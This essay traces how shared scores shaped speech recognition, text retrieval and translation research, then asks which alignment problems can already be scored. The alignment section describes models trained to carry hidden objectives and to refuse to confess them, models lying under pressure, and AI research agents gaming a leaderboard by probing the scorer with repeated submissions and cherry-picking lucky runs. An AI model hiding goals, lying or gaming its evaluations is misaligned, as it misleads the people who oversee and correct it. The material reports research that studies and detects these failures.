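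The same research is the best defence of scoring, because Koenecke's team used the word error rate to show the disparity. Without an agreed measure, the companies could more easily have dismissed the complaints as anecdotes. The fault lay in the choice of recordings and in reporting only the average. Testers can correct both by publishing a separate error rate for each group.

Separate rates also need careful reading. In one study of broadcast news, recognizers did better on women than on men, at least partly because the women in the recordings were more often newsreaders and interviewers, who spoke formally, while the men were more often guests, who hesitated and repeated themselves. In a study of speech read aloud, where women were underrepresented in the training data, recognizers did better on men. Adding more women's recordings improved the results for women without making those for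 men worse.

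## Was it the shared score, the method, the data or the money that decided the matter?

The last of DARPA's main speech contractors switched to statistical methods between 1986 and 1989. The first common tests came in 1987 and may have contributed to the switch. By then, IBM's method had also worked for years, computers had become much faster, and DARPA was paying for speech research again. Participants and historians still disagree about which mattered most.

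### Who credits what

In *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, Liberman (2015) gives most of the credit to the common task method, his name for DARPA's way of testing rival laboratories on shared data. He thinks the resulting change in research culture probably mattered more than either the growth of digital text or better machine learning and the computing power to run it. An objective score persuaded sponsors to fund the work and keep funding it, and it let researchers test every small change themselves. The exchange of methods and results also became so valuable that groups joined without funding.

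Liberman also suggests that such tests would favour statistics because every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence. Choosing an interpretation then becomes a kind of gambling, in which it helps to know the odds. Estimating the odds takes many examples, which makes shared data more valuable and gives more groups a reason to take part.

In 2017, the statistician David Donoho made the broader claim that common tasks, combined with a focus on prediction, were the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He wrote that machine learning had succeeded essentially in the fields that used common tasks systematically. He defined a common task by three parts: public training data that includes the right answers, enrolled competitors who try to learn a rule from that data, and a referee who runs each rule on hidden data and reports the score automatically.

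In Jelinek's account, the decisive step was to treat speech as a message sent over a noisy channel. His group at IBM had made this work on real text years before DARPA's first common test. IBM's slogan, "There's no data like more data", points to another cause, the supply of examples and of machines fast enough to use them. Church and Hestness stress money, because they believe no programme could have won American funding in the mid-1980s without an evaluation.

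According to a review by Green (2026), the historian Xiaochang Li argues in *Divination Engines* (2026) that the particular advantage of statistical systems was less their performance than how effectively researchers could test them. Li also traces the method to IBM's business. Because IBM sold computers, it had a commercial reason to like "brute-force" techniques, and it adopted them before there was enough data to use them properly. On this view, the method created the demand for data.

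### Money without a common test

DARPA's contractors were as divided over methods at the end of the 1971–76 programme as at the start, so money alone can't explain what happened after 1986.

The first programme already had a statistical method. James Baker's Dragon made fewer errors than Hearsay-I, but using it in 1975 meant long waits. Faster computers had made this much less of a problem by 1987, so they probably deserve some of the credit that people give to the tests.

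The supply of data is a weaker candidate for those years, because DARPA's first common task used a small set of sentences, and large amounts of digital text became available only later. But DARPA did pay for the recordings, and the laboratories received them together with the test, so nobody can say how the contractors would have behaved with only the recordings or only the scores.

### IBM on its own

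IBM had money, computers and the statistical method, but no rivals taking the same test and no outside referee. It still built a recognizer that worked, which is the best evidence for Jelinek's account. Donoho describes IBM's translation research as an early application of the common task framework, but it doesn't meet his own definition because no other competitors had enrolled. He also says DARPA had adopted the framework for translation by the late 1980s, but DARPA used it for speech first and held its first translation evaluation in 1992.

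Liberman points out, though, that Jelinek's group at IBM compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using measures calculated by computer. The IBM case therefore shows that the method could succeed without a contest, but not that it could have succeeded without measurement.

IBM's success persuaded few other laboratories to adopt its method. IBM published the method from the mid-1970s onward, but ten years later CMU, SRI and MIT's main campus were still using other approaches. BBN and Lincoln Laboratory had moved to hidden Markov models by 1986, so publication and ordinary professional contact were enough for some. The others switched after the tests began. They might have done so anyway, but probably not all within three years.

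Li's point about IBM's commercial interest fits Jelinek's recollection that the company took up speech recognition because it would require computing power, which IBM sold. That interest helps explain why IBM paid for more than a decade of research and tolerated slow programs. It explains the mathematics less well, because Baker developed nearly the same model at CMU without that commercial motive. Both models seem more likely to have drawn on Leonard Baum's mathematics.

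The record supports Li on the order of events. Jelinek went to DARPA in 1987 to ask for a large collection of text, years after his group had started using methods that needed one. According to Liberman, DARPA's own efforts grew partly out of Jelinek's attempts, from the mid-1980s, to share the cost of dictionaries and translated text with outsiders. In 1989 IBM gave its matched French and English parliamentary proceedings to a data collection run by the Association for Computational Linguistics.

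### Were statistical systems just easier to test?

Li's main argument holds for speech recognition with some adjustment. The word error rate doesn't depend on how a system finds its words, so CMU's hand-built ANGEL could be scored on the same test as SPHINX. The advantage of a statistical system came after the test, when its designers could retrain it automatically and test it again. This made statistical systems easier to improve by testing, which is a different advantage from being right about language.

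The argument is stronger for translation. Because BLEU underrated Systran, ranking systems by it would have favoured statistical systems even where readers preferred rule-based ones. Li also suggests why translation caused more conflict. According to Green, statistical speech recognition had what Li calls the "alibi of acoustics", meaning that people could treat it as a problem about sound and excuse the missing linguistics, which they could not do for translation.

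Such resistance may explain some of the delay in machine translation, but the field switched to statistics after BLEU, not after DARPA's evaluations of 1992–94. This is the best evidence that a score has to be practical enough for daily use, although computers and translation models had also improved by then.

A score can do little once a method stops producing gains, as later happened in speech recognition. Liberman notes that error rates on the Switchboard telephone conversations stalled at 20–30% around 2000. Researchers still had the recordings, the scoring program and many small ideas to try, but the next large gain came only with neural networks.

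### Dozens of laboratories and four contracts

Text retrieval, the search for relevant documents in a large collection, provides a test of the money explanation. According to NIST, the field's early shared test collections held about 10,000 documents at most, because obtaining and labelling more cost too much. Groups sometimes used the same collection but made no concerted effort to compare results. The 2025 Language Log post *TREC* quotes the British researcher Karen Sparck Jones, who complained in 1981 that two decades of tests showed a striking "lack of consolidation". Shared data and a numerical score had not been enough to make the results cumulative.

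In 1989 officials from several US agencies began planning TIPSTER, a research programme on processing text. In *Evaluation Driven Research*, an insider's account from 1996, John Prange recalls that they looked "with envy" at DARPA's speech programme, attributed its vitality to its evaluations and set out to copy them. One result was the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* says that Donna Harman and Charles Wayne started it in 1992 as one of TIPSTER's three evaluations and opened it to groups that DARPA did not fund.

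Each system received descriptions of 50 topics and searched about two gigabytes of text for documents on each. The two measures of the result are precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returned. If a system returns ten documents, including four of the 16 relevant ones in the collection, its precision is 40% and its recall is 25%.

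Recall is difficult to measure because it requires knowing how many relevant documents exist. At a minute per document, one person would need about eight working years to check a million documents for a single topic. TREC's judges therefore looked only at documents that at least one system had proposed, a method that Church and Hestness call post hoc judging. The organizers usually assume that the rest are irrelevant, so a later system may get no credit for finding relevant documents that no earlier system proposed.

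TIPSTER paid only four contractors to work on retrieval, but Harman, in *The Text REtrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, counts 25 participating systems in 1992 and 36 in 1995, including systems from most of the major retrieval software companies. These groups came at their own expense for the test collection, the relevance judgments and the discussion. Prange says that in TIPSTER one participant would report a successful technique at a workshop, and at the next workshop several others would explain how they had used it. He helped to run the programme, so he had reason to think well of it, but he grants that some of the advances would have happened anyway.

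Public money was still essential because it paid for what the groups shared. The collection held 1,077,909 documents from seven sources. According to Language Log, the organizers had to find truckloads of old computer tapes, decode incompatible formats and negotiate the legal rights. Prange says the sponsors badly underestimated the work of preparing data. An extra $5 million from a fund set up by Congress helped them finish it.

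Many retrieval researchers already used statistics when TREC began, so it did not move the field from rules to statistics. In the first round, techniques based on language processing did about as well as statistical ones. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, judged that the field had since converged on a solid statistical technology, but that precision had levelled off at 30–40%. Even laborious manual work on the queries raised it only to about 50%. The well-run common test had helped to settle which methods worked, but it had not kept progress from slowing.

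### When people disagree about the answer

Sparck Jones compared six tasks that DARPA had evaluated in broadly the same style. Speech recognition suited that style best, since speech has an obvious right transcript. The answer keys for information extraction, in which a program reads news reports and fills in a form, involved arbitrary choices, though their detail made the task look similar to speech recognition. Her example is "Ruritanian Nativists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandian delinquencies." If the form asks for the reason, the answer could be that he was a Grandian, that he was a conspicuous one, or that he formally represented the country. The right entry depends on what the form is for, which the tests didn't specify.

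Overall performance on extraction was only about 50%. Systems did best at finding names, which is easier than the rest of the task and also less open to dispute. Summarizing was worse still, because four quite different summaries of the same text may all be legitimate. These tasks had government sponsors, rival laboratories and numerical scores, so a common test is not enough by itself.

Within a single project, the air travel task ATIS, transcription was easy to score, but checking the answer to each question separately missed much of what makes a conversation useful. Sparck Jones imagines a system that recognizes only part of a request and asks a follow-up question. After the same number of turns, it has as much information as a system that recognized every word. Its word error rate is much worse, but the traveller is no worse off. A fair test would have needed many users and whole conversations,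 at much greater expense.

DARPA's best-known speech tests after ATIS scored the transcription of telephone conversations and broadcast news. That fits Li's argument well, because the sponsors continued with the part of the problem they knew how to score.

A country that did similar research without the DARPA tests would be a useful comparison. Europe isn't a clean one, because its laboratories could enter the tests, as Cambridge University's did.

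### What the comparisons can separate

| Case | Did rivals take the same test? | Was there a cheap automatic score? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech, 1971–76 | only within CMU | none that everyone accepted | laboratories kept their own methods |
| IBM speech, 1972–87 | no | yes | the method worked, but few outsiders adopted it |
| DARPA speech, 1987–89 | yes | yes | the remaining contractors switched |
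| DARPA translation, 1992–94 | yes, in part | no | the field stayed divided |
| Translation, 2001–05 | yes | yes | statistical systems became dominant |
| Text retrieval before 1992 | rarely | yes, on small collections | results did not build on one another |
| TREC, from 1992 | yes | yes, once people had judged the documents | dozens of groups joined and converged |

The shared score explains well how fast and how widely a method spread, but it explains little about where the method came from. In every case a promising statistical method already existed, so none of them shows what a common test would do for a field that doesn't have one yet.

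Money explains little unless it pays for something the laboratories share. After 1986, its effect also can't be separated from that of the shared score, because the funding paid for the evaluations that helped to justify it.

The score and the method are also hard to separate because a correct transcript can be used both to mark a recognizer and to train one. Wherever people can supply many correct answers, a referee can run a contest and a program can learn from examples. Machine learning would therefore tend to succeed in fields that hold contests even if the contests contributed nothing, which weakens the inference from Donoho's observation. Translation is better evidence, because Candide had millions of sentence pairs long before BLEU.

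### What the shared target depended on

A shared target is a goal that rival groups accept and can use to compare their results numerically. It first needed an answer that people could supply and agree on. This looks necessary, because extraction and summarizing fared much worse under similar arrangements. The agreement can be somewhat artificial. At TREC, a single retired analyst judged each topic, and competitors accepted that person's view of what was relevant. It also helped a great deal that ordinary people could supply the answers. Any careful listener can transcribe a sentence, while DARPA struggled to find professional translators who could spare a week.

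An automatic score that takes little effort to compute also looks necessary for a rapid change, though there is less evidence for this and it comes mainly from translation. The score can still depend on a lot of human work done beforehand, like that of TREC's judges, as long as researchers can then reuse the results without involving the judges again.

A test score is meaningless unless the test data are new to the system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for treating a score as an estimate of performance on new examples: the test data are independent of the system, they are a random sample of the cases of interest, and there are enough of them. In DARPA's first programme, Harpy's results on its training sentences greatly overstated how well it handled new ones. Hearsay-II's final test had so few sentences that its true error rate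 could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 29%.

Someone also had to pay for the data and the testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his data to other researchers. They credit DARPA with the authority and resources to turn such principles into a norm. The resources seem to have been necessary. The authority helped at the start, when researchers complained about being tested, but TREC attracted most of its participants without any power over them.

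As far as anyone can tell, the neutral scorer helped but did not decide the matter. NIST gave sponsors and competitors a reason to trust the official results. But IBM made steady progress while scoring its own systems, and translation researchers adopted the BLEU metric although it came from a competitor. No case shows what would have happened to DARPA's speech tests without a neutral scorer.

Being able to raise the difficulty also helped. Prange advised sponsors to set tasks that were hard, but not so hard that people wouldn't try them. DARPA did this when it moved from questions about ships to newspapers and telephone calls, which kept the programme worthwhile for years. But the contractors had already switched to statistics during the first and easiest task.

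Researchers accepted the test largely regardless of whether gains on it carried over to use. Systems did much worse on sponsors' real problems than in academic contests, but laboratories kept competing. Donoho writes that the winner of such a contest is essentially ready for immediate use, but he adds in a footnote that Netflix never used the program that won its $1 million prize for predicting customers' choices of films. Prange warned that whatever a sponsor decides to measure will get more attention, even if the real problem lies elsewhere. He retells the story of a man who lost his watch across the road but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there.

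Anyone who wants a useful machine therefore needs this condition to hold, and needs separate evidence that it does. Dictation came close to meeting it automatically, since the user has to correct every wrong word. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that common tasks were designed for practical, tightly defined jobs like this, where one can ask whether the test resembles the work. They think researchers went wrong when they began treating scores on particular collections of pictures or sentences as measures of general abilities such as "visual understanding", because no one could say what a representative test of such an ability would contain.

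## Which problems in AI alignment can already be scored?

AI alignment has a much less clearly defined goal than transcribing speech. Marks (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* with an imaginary conversation in which Bob asks Alice, an alignment researcher, what she is trying to achieve. Bob guesses that she wants to stop users from tricking a model into harmful answers, to make the model helpful and harmless, or to find particular faults and train them away. Each guess is partly right, but Alice cannot name a result that would clearly count as progress, because fixing one fault while leaving similar ones in place might or might not be a real advance. Marks contrasts this with neural network design, where everyone tries to lower perplexity, the measure Jelinek's group used for its language models.

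At least five narrower problems in alignment research can already be scored. Researchers can measure how often an auditor finds a flaw planted in a model, how well a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, how much a method reduces known kinds of misbehaviour, how often a model lies under pressure, and how well an account of a model's internal workings matches what the model does.

### The case for a number

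In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that metrics drive machine learning. They conclude that anyone who wants researchers to work on a neglected problem must define a metric for it and turn that into a benchmark, a fixed test with a standard score. They call a good benchmark a microcosm, simple enough to make progress on and close enough to the real problem for the progress to be useful.

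Hendrycks and Woodside think a benchmark's qualities multiply, so one bad fault can ruin it. Even a test of something important will fail if its software is painful to install. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so a few become standard and most disappear. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that a benchmark produce one number, with a clear floor and ceiling, and that existing systems score badly on it. It should contain enough examples to detect a 1% improvement, usually a few thousand, and need no human judges once it is finished. They advise against changing a benchmark often, since old and new scores would no longer be comparable. They expect researchers to replace it when systems solve it, though they add that solving a benchmark doesn't mean solving the problem.

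Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Marks, thinks this is the wrong ambition for alignment. He argues that great advances change what scientists think is worth measuring, so nobody can predict which number they will improve. In his view, if physicists after Galileo had organized their field around a number, they would have missed most of what came later. Ngo also thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks agrees about bad metrics, but says he is defending one particular metric, which critics should judge on its merits.

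Word error rate remained usable in speech recognition after a complete change of method, because the right transcript does not depend on anyone's theory of language. BLEU, a score for machine translation, was less fair to systems of different kinds because it rewarded particular wordings. A score for alignment is more likely to outlast today's methods if its right answers do not come from those methods.

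### Finding a flaw that someone planted

There is no answer key for an audit of an ordinary AI model, because nobody knows what hidden faults the model has. Researchers get around this with an auditing game, in which one team deliberately trains a fault into a model and other people try to find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the program that grades answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams asked to find the aim did so. But people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test, and Marks estimates that the model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person, though he thinks he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

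In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. These combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

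The investigator, a small Claude model, questions a target and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model checks whether any of the guesses is right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on every target with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | the investigator only converses with the target | 35.5% |
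| Text completion, with a helper model | the target continues raw text, from many openings that a second model writes | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | the target writes what the user would say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | the target continues an answer whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Petri | the investigator reads summaries of conversations that an automated auditing program held with the target | 30.9% |
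| Honesty steering | the tool shifts the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

Two of these tools made the investigator worse. With Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. Under honesty steering, targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions. A tool could also produce good evidence that the investigator failed to use, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

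The averages combine very different results for different targets. Across all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned theirs from conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

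One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can label), and in 15 with the best tools. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the improvement may be smaller on a new model.

Fabien Roger had predicted, in a reply to Marks, that most auditing methods would score close to 0% or 100% on any given model, and that the hard and valuable part would be building good models to test them on. Results of 1 in 16 and 15 in 16 fit his prediction, but 8 in 16 does not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares versions of the same planted behaviour that were equally strong but came from different training methods. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words did much better on some versions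 than on others, and the pattern changed with the behaviour, the tool and the type of model. A success rate therefore depends on how the flaw was planted as well as on the quality of the tool, which is another reason to care how the test models are built.

The ranking of tools may also apply only to current models. In the same discussion as Roger, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that today's models are poor at hiding secret aims, which makes those aims easy to expose through the models' behaviour. AuditBench's best tools all work by examining behaviour.

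The auditing game works well as a shared target because the right answer is a fact about how someone trained the model, and it does not favour any method of finding it. An AI investigator can also repeat the game cheaply. However, the game lacks withheld data because Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and described all 14 behaviours. Other groups can now practise on these models, but a fair contest would need new ones.

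### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Some of the labels they use for training will then be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The score compares the three:

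performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test examples right, the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels, and the student gets 75% after training on the weak labels. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its score is 0.75. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0.

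Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, simple training typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But no method worked in every setting, and results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

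The right answers here are ordinary labels for tasks that people can already do. This makes the score objective and easy to compute, but it replaces the real problem with an analogy. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that a small model's mistakes may differ from a person's. They also noted that GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included human-level answers to such tasks, whereas a future system's superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out.

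By 2026, AI agents were working on the problem themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chatbot answers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, reaching 0.97 in five days. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

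The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so an agent could change only its answer to one test question and learn the right answer from whether the score went up. Some trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score highest. On a mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

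DARPA's contractors had also tested their systems every day, but on practice data, while the official rounds used new recordings. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check by trying two of the agents' ideas on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The best idea worked on both mathematics and computer code, and the other only on mathematics. In a third test, they tried one of the top ideas on a production-scale Claude model, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspected that they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

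The formula is more widely used than any single test. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists more than a dozen other papers on the subject, ranging from image recognition to pure theory. Scores of 0.97 on one pair of models and 0.8 on another are no more comparable than word error rates on two different tasks. The ratio is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, one percentage point gained by luck raises the ratio by 0.5. A contest would have to fix the two models and the data, as the 1993 hub test fixed the recordings and the language model.

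### Reducing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of the many kinds of misbehaviour for which other researchers had already built benchmarks. They include sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief, and reward hacking, in which it exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The others are deception, hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, social bias, privacy violation and concealing uncertainty.

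For each failure, AI agents tried to improve a small open model on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, the kind of average SPEC uses to compare computers. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

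Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. A monitoring program read the code before each run. The evaluation disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents could not see one further benchmark for each failure.

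On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in open-ended conversations with Petri. Improving on only one benchmark did not produce gains elsewhere, which supports Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to build variety into a test. The failures did not disappear; in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

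Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, also competed in the study. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

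The agents had one large advantage, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They saw a score after every attempt and could try again, and their result was the best of about 150 methods. The human researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it had done. Speech researchers in the late 1980s had also found that they gained a lot from testing every change overnight. The experiment is better evidence that quick scores help than that people's and agents' ideas differ in quality.

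The agents reproduced some features of DARPA's workshops by posting their results and code to a shared forum and a leaderboard. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. The agents also tended to adopt the same approach, and 98% of their sycophancy methods trained the model on its own better answers. They were all copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, whereas DARPA's laboratories came to the tests from different traditions.

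The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best version of Opus scored 65% on Petri's measure, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This measure was close to what a developer would use on a real product, although it covered only the ten failures.

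Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much other alignment research consists of vaguer, hard-to-supervise tasks in which people and AI agents may overlook the same errors. A leaderboard would not reveal those errors.

### Honesty under pressure

A test of factual knowledge cannot distinguish a model that is lying from one that is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

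One of the neutral questions is whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. Suppose a model consistently answers no, but when asked to write publicity for the zoo, it invites visitors to see the mammoths. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts the model's earlier answers. If the model had consistently said that the zoo did have mammoths, the same advertisement would count as an honest mistake. An AI judge works out which answer each response implies, and a program compares those answers.

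*The MASK Benchmark* takes its answer key from the model itself, so a better-informed model gains no automatic advantage. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, publishing 1,000 and keeping back 500. Among the ten models they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. In a forum post about the benchmark, the researchers said they were confident that honesty did not improve with scale, but not confident that it got worse.

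Scores have risen a lot since then. Scale Labs' public *MASK* leaderboard ranks models on the 500 private examples by honesty score, the percentage of examples on which a model does not lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3%, and the two highest scores are just above 96%.

In these figures, a model gets full credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief, because it has not lied in either case. A model that refused to commit itself to anything would therefore score 100%. Scale Labs reports that evasions and responses without a consistent belief make up about 25–35% of the total.

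The automatic judge is a second problem. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the judge on 86.4% of them. The best models now have only about 4% left to gain, less than the 13.6% on which the judge and the researchers disagreed. The judge may be more reliable on these models' answers, but without a new check nobody can tell how many of the remaining answers it marks as lies really are lies. Word error rate had the same problem once recognizers made about as few errors as careful transcribers.

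The private set is also small, with 500 examples. Hendrycks, who co-wrote MASK, recommends a few thousand. For a model that scores 96%, the choice of examples alone gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Scale Labs reports a margin of 0.41 points for the leader, which is too narrow to include this error, so it presumably reflects only repeated runs on the same examples.

Even so, MASK comes close to a workable shared target. It has withheld data, a clear definition and a low cost per test, and researchers elsewhere have used it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses it to test a way of adjusting a model's internal activity. Its main weakness now is that the leading models score near the maximum, a point at which DARPA would have moved on to a harder task.

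### Explaining how a model works inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a group of parts that together perform a task. It is hard to know whether a proposed circuit is the right one, because nobody designed the network and so there is no plan to compare the circuit with.

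*MIB* (2025), by Mueller and colleagues, answers this with an experiment on the network. The tester disables everything outside the proposed circuit and sees how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything disabled) / (whole model − everything disabled)

If the whole model gets 90% of the questions right, the disabled model gets 50% by chance and the circuit alone gets 86%, the circuit's faithfulness is (86 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.9. A circuit containing the entire network would score 1 without explaining anything, so the benchmark compares methods over a range of circuit sizes. Like performance gap recovered and Chen's score, faithfulness measures how much of the gap between a lower and an upper reference score has been closed.

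A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a network stores a quantity, such as the digit to carry in an addition. The tester replaces the stored value with one from a different sum and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In the first results, the features that sparse autoencoders find were no better for this than the network's raw units. Many researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, so the result shows that a shared test can produce findings that researchers would not welcome.

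The benchmark has a private test set and public leaderboards, and an academic workshop ran a contest on it in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods. The teams made notable gains at finding circuits, partly by combining existing methods. Only one team entered the contest's second part.

Interpretability researchers have not settled on this or any other common test. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), each paper comes with its own code and file formats, so anyone who wants to compare methods has to write programs to connect them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, reports that the field still lacks widely accepted standards and that different groups optimize for different things. It also treats it as an open question whether explanations of this kind have an objectively right answer.

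Faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that anyone understands what the circuit does. Two newer tests evaluate the explanation itself. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses networks trained to follow known programs, so each program supplies the correct explanation. An AI agent also cannot recite a published explanation it saw in training, as it might with an ordinary network. But these networks may be easier to explain than ones that developed their own way of doing a task.

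*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses models' ordinary behaviour. It scores tools by how much they help an AI agent predict the results of experiments that change something about the situation. Those results determine the right answer, whatever theory a tool relies on. Of the available measures of explanation, this one comes closest to the independence of the word error rate, but a tool that predicted well and explained nothing would still receive a perfect score.

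### Who runs the tests

DARPA's speech evaluations had an outside scorer, fresh test data, a regular timetable and many competing laboratories. The five alignment measures have some of these features, but none has all four.

The BlackboxNLP contest is the most similar in form to DARPA's evaluations, because separate teams brought their own methods to the same task and the organizers compared the results. But only three teams took part, compared with eleven groups in DARPA's first hub test.

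MASK has the most competitors, with dozens of models on its leaderboard. Scale Labs does not make the leading models it ranks, which gives it some independence, though its staff helped to write the benchmark. But the leaderboard compares finished products, whose developers used different data and amounts of computing power and combined many methods. When Claude Sonnet 4 scores 23 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outsiders cannot tell what made the difference, whereas DARPA's contractors explained their methods at its workshops.

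Anthropic's staff and research fellows produced the main 2026 results on planted flaws, weak supervision and the ten failures. In each case, the same team designed the task, ran the competing methods and scored them. The teams published their code, and Chen and colleagues took serious precautions against gaming, but IBM also tested its own recognizer carefully in the 1970s and 1980s and persuaded few outsiders. The groups also overlap. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, for example, co-wrote the 2023 paper on weak supervision and both 2026 studies by automated researchers.

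AI agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days, so rival laboratories may be less necessary for producing ideas. But agents also find the weaknesses in a test much faster than people do, which increases the need for a referee. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

The auditing game would be the easiest of the five to turn into regular rounds. A referee could train new flaws into models in secret, let every group investigate them for a fixed time, and publish the answers afterwards. By Marks's estimate, ten new models as elaborate as the one from 2025 would take 15 to 30 months of one person's work, which a government agency or a large charity could fund.

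| Candidate | Source of the right answer | Cheap automatic score? | Withheld test data? | Outside scorer? | Rival groups and repeated rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted flaws (AuditBench) | the people who planted the flaw | yes, with an AI judge | no, the models are public | no | one team compared all the tools |
| Learning from a weaker supervisor | existing labels for tasks people can do | yes | partly, because agents extracted some of the labels | no | many groups, but no common test |
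| Reducing ten known failures | rules and AI judges in existing benchmarks | yes | yes, one hidden benchmark for each failure | no | AI agents against single proposals from 28 people |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | the model's own answers to neutral questions | yes, with an AI judge | yes, 500 examples | partly, a co-author of the benchmark | dozens of finished models, on a continuous leaderboard |
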